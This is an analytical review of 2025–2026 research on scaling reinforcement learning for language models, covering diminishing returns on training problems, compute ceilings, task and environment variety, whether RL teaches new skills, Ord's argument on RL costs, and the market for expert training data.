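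Returns diminish even when the problems are new. Tan and colleagues studied Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that the share of test problems a model got wrong fell roughly as a power law in the number of training problems, as loss does in pretraining. Larger models learned more from each problem, but the advantage of size grew slowly beyond 32 billion parameters.

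*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) offers a sensible way to reconcile the results from tiny and large datasets. A few hundred problems can be enough if a capable model solves them some of the time, but skills that are rare in the model or spread over many subjects require more. The one-problem result is therefore weak evidence of how many tasks a developer needs to teach a model something it can barely do.

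### The ceiling on a fixed set of problems

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out what happens as RL compute grows. They fitted this curve to the share of solutions that were correct:

R_C = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R_0 is the starting score, R_C is the score after C units of compute, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. In one fit B was about 2, which means that twice C_mid gives 80% of the possible gain, four times gives 94% and eight times gives 98%. The best recipe had a ceiling of 0.61, with an error of about 0.02. The early part of a run predicted the later part well, up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

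The reinforcement learning (RL) curve levels off much faster than a pretraining curve. Extra compute in the main experiments went to more passes over about 52,000 maths problems, so the curve shows the limit of one model on one set of problems. Calculating the model's output scores (logits) more precisely raised that limit from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Longer solutions also raised it, and a larger model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final score with a sixth of the RL compute. Khatri and colleagues leave the effect of adding new problems to future work.

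### More tasks or more kinds of task

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between adding more attempts at the same tasks, more tasks under the same rules, and new environments with different rules. An environment is a small software world where a model can act, such as a flight database with tools for searching and booking. More tasks under the same rules mostly increase the quantity of data, while new environments mostly increase its coverage.

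In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report the largest of the 2026 experiments on environments. They had AI agents find data on the web and build 1,978 environments containing 19,822 tools, then trained models on different numbers of environments. The average score in four areas of tool use rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them. The biggest jumps came between 10 and 500 environments, and going from 500 to 1,978 added less. More environments may also have meant more tasks, in which case the gain does not come from variety alone.

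Dong and colleagues also tried diagnosing a trained model's weaknesses and generating new tasks to address them. The first round raised the larger model's score on a database test by 6.8 points and the second raised it by 1.8, so returns diminished even with targeted tasks.

*EnvFactory* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with a bigger gain from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85, and suggests that the later environments overlapped with the earlier ones. But the second step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first, so it would probably have produced a smaller gain even without overlap.

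Variety seems to help more than quantity. For *DIVE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built tasks around 373 real tools, some general-purpose and others for finance, biology, medicine and academic research. Training on these tasks, first by imitation and then by RL, raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on nine unfamiliar tests by 22 points. In their comparisons, adding variety improved performance on unfamiliar tasks more than adding data of the same kind, even when the more varied set was a quarter of the size. Many of the generated tasks were of no use for RL. From a pool of 38,000, Chen and colleagues chose 3,200 that the model had solved between one and five times in eight attempts.

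Two other results support the same conclusion. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) found that a Llama model did better on unfamiliar maths tests after training on 20,000 machine-written problems of four types than after training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. In *Learning from Less* (2026), a mixture of easy and hard problems was up to five times as sample-efficient when compute was limited. *Forge* (2026) makes the stronger claim that variety matters more than quantity, but on weaker evidence. A model trained on ten types of optimisation task scored 53.6 on unfamiliar tests, and one trained on three types scored 53.0. This 0.6-point gap shows at most that spreading the same training over more types did no harm.

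Developers need varied tasks because skills learned through RL often don't carry over to other kinds of task. Tan and colleagues saw steady gains on new maths questions, hardly any on coding and science, and losses on logic puzzles in the larger models. If this holds for the best models, developers will have to build tasks for most of the skills they want, and the supply of new kinds of checkable work will matter more than the supply of maths problems.

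### Whether RL teaches new skills

Many researchers think that RL mostly makes a model use abilities it already has. If so, web text deserves part of the credit for RL's gains, since pretraining supplied the abilities. The usual test compares the trained model with its base model over many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in N attempts is:

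1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If RL makes correct solutions to that problem ten times rarer, the chance falls to 10%, even if the model has become far more reliable on other problems.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used RL to train two models on 48,000 maths problems. On most maths tests, the trained models solved more problems than before on a single attempt, but fewer when given 1,024 attempts at each. On tasks where the base model rarely succeeded, RL increased the number solved within 1,024 attempts. For example, on a puzzle called BoxNet, one model's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on a single attempt and from 34.0% to 51.0% over 1,024. RL can therefore widen or narrow the range of problems a model solves.

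Cheng and colleagues also compared one of the models' methods before and after RL, using 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) also found less variety after training in 14 of 15 comparisons, though training again on the model's earlier successes helped. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method absent from all 16 of the base model's answers. On one coding question, the base model always compared every pair of positions, while the trained model usually did a faster binary search. The base model may already have been able to use these methods, because a method it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being absent from 16 answers.

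Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for where RL makes a difference. They had a base model answer 120 problems from the AIME mathematics contest, and used the RL-trained version's token only where the two models' top token choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions.

| Method | Correct on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
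| Same opening, base model's first choice where the models disagree | 14.7% |
| RL model's choice where the models disagree | 18.4% |
| RL model | 19.3% |

The base model wrote 96% of the text and still recovered 90.5% of the gain, so it had most of the necessary skills. A single opening word recovered 35%, probably because it leads into a more careful style of answer. But at the points where the models disagreed, the base model's first choices helped much less than the RL model's, so the RL model had learned something about which step to take. With 256 attempts per problem, the two models combined solved 67.5% of the problems and the RL model alone solved 61.4%. Some of these successes may be lucky guesses, since every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

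In long tasks, making a model more reliable at steps it already sometimes gets right can amount to giving it a new ability. If a task requires 20 correct decisions in a row, raising the chance of each from 50% to 97% raises the chance of success from about one in a million to more than half. Whether this counts as a new skill is mostly a matter of definition, but nobody could have used the base model for the task.

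The base model limits which tasks RL can start with, because a task it never solves gives no training signal. Developers can start with easier tasks or expert demonstrations, and each improvement brings harder tasks within reach. Better pretraining also helps the model reach harder tasks, so a shortage of text could eventually slow RL as well. But the recent gains didn't necessarily come from more web text. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same pretraining loss and very different capability scores, so RL was building on text the developer had already used.

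### Ord's argument that RL scales badly

Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) that compute will run out before RL has achieved much more. He starts with two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Giving the model 100 times as much compute to think about each answer raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Going from 20% to 80% by RL training alone would therefore take roughly 10,000 times as much RL training. OpenAI's chart for o3 fits this estimate, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% as RL training increased 10,000-fold.

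Scaling up RL looked cheap because so little was spent on it at first. If RL accounts for 1% of a model's training cost, using ten times as much adds little to the total. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, which a chart from xAI suggested had happened with its Grok 4 model, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord estimates that a gain as big as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in RL compute, which is infeasible. He expected one or two more jumps in reasoning from cheap RL, after which most gains would have to come from having models reason for longer, which makes every answer cost more.

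In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI agrees that RL works largely by letting models make good use of longer answers, but doubts the 10,000-fold figure, which comes from a few points on charts with little detail. Both models also date from a time when OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient, and methods have since improved. The recipe developed by Khatri and colleagues had more than twice the slope of an older method on comparable tests, though at much smaller scale. Epoch AI also expects better and more varied tasks to have raised the returns.

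The high cost of long answers may be temporary too. In April 2025, an OpenAI model needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, a newer one needed 5 million. Its price per token was higher, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates that such costs generally fall 5- to 10-fold a year, partly because developers train smaller models on the reasoning of larger ones.

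I think the reply weakens Ord's numbers more than his main point. A tenfold increase in RL compute is now expensive, so developers can't repeat the early gains just by training longer. But his curves describe particular methods and collections of tasks, and developers have been changing both. Later results don't settle the question, because OpenAI and Anthropic also improved their pretraining in 2026.

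### Paying experts for data

If returns depend on new kinds of task, someone has to create those tasks. Forethought describes how the business of producing training data has moved from cheap crowdsourced labelling to material from specialists. OpenAI's Project Mercury reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Scale AI now hires people with professional credentials to write demonstrations and reinforcement learning environments, and the start-up Mechanize turns real software systems into difficult tasks.

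Public information about how much companies spend is much weaker than information about what they buy. Beren Millidge's figure of about a billion dollars in revenue each for Scale AI and Surge AI indicates the market's rough size, but it is not a total for 2026 and does not separate RL environments from other data work. The revenue shows that developers value the data, but not whether the latest billion dollars improved models as much as the previous billion.

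A demonstration shows one way of doing a job, and training on it repeatedly is like repeating any other text. In a reinforcement learning environment, a model can make many new attempts at the same checkable task. Tan and colleagues found 25 passes safe in maths, and at 16 attempts per pass, one task would provide 400 attempts. This makes a high price per task easier to justify, provided that the model doesn't master the task in the first few passes.

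*The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* points out that competitors can train on a model's answers and get some of the benefit of the expert data its developer paid for. This can weaken the case for buying such data. Automatic task construction, as in *Agent-World*, is also an alternative to hiring human specialists. But *DIVE* used a Claude model to write tasks for a much smaller model, so a leading developer should expect less from this method, as from rewritten web text.

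### Going beyond the best human work

Forethought expects data quality to become harder to improve once models pass the best human experts. Until then, developers can filter out bad text, hire better experts or have models reproduce software that people have already built. All of these bring the data closer to the best that people can produce, which Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling. Above that ceiling, AI systems have no human examples to copy, so they have to construct better ones themselves, for instance by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual and training on the result.

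Forethought expects this to slow progress without stopping it. Each further improvement might take, say, 50% longer, but the slowdown would be about the same at every stage, so progress could still accelerate if it would have otherwise. The assumption of a constant slowdown is doubtful, because checking whether an answer is good could become harder as models move further beyond what people understand.

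When a program can check the answer, however, developers can already train systems that surpass human experts. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned chess and Go by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. It needed no expert games because the rules determine the winner. OpenAI's recent models have solved mathematics problems that researchers had failed to solve for years. A correct proof of this kind is better than any human attempt at the problem, and developers can add it to the training data for the next model.

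Hard problems are also often easier to make than to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers to create a factoring problem whose answer is already known. Chen and colleagues used the same approach for tool use, running the tools first and then writing questions that the results answered. Such methods can supply difficult tasks without an expert who can solve them, though a task is still useless for RL if the model never succeeds at it.

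Forethought mentions a reason to expect a small slowdown. In many areas, data has been approaching the human-quality ceiling for some time, and if progress there hasn't slowed, the ceiling can't matter much. Capability scores kept rising during 2026, which fits this argument, but those scores cover mathematics and code, where checks are plentiful, better than they cover most other work.

### Where checks are scarce

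Automatic checks can be poor even in software. Dong and colleagues kept a generated tool if it passed more than half of its own tests, so some of their environments may have rewarded wrong answers. Other work, such as choosing a promising research question, may be impossible to test automatically. Forethought notes that coding data is abundant but little data demonstrates good research judgement. Expert demonstrations can help a model acquire such skills, but imitation alone provides no way to measure whether the model has outperformed the expert.

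In the natural sciences, records of expert work are scarce and results can be hard to check. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* argues that published papers record the end of the scientific process and omit most of the failed experiments, discussions and changes of plan. More web text would not supply those records, because scientists rarely publish them. A program can check a mathematical proof, but a claim about a new material or drug may need a laboratory test. Simulations can replace some experiments if they are accurate enough. Without a simulation, a single RL step of the size that Khatri and colleagues used, with 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, would require 768 experiments.
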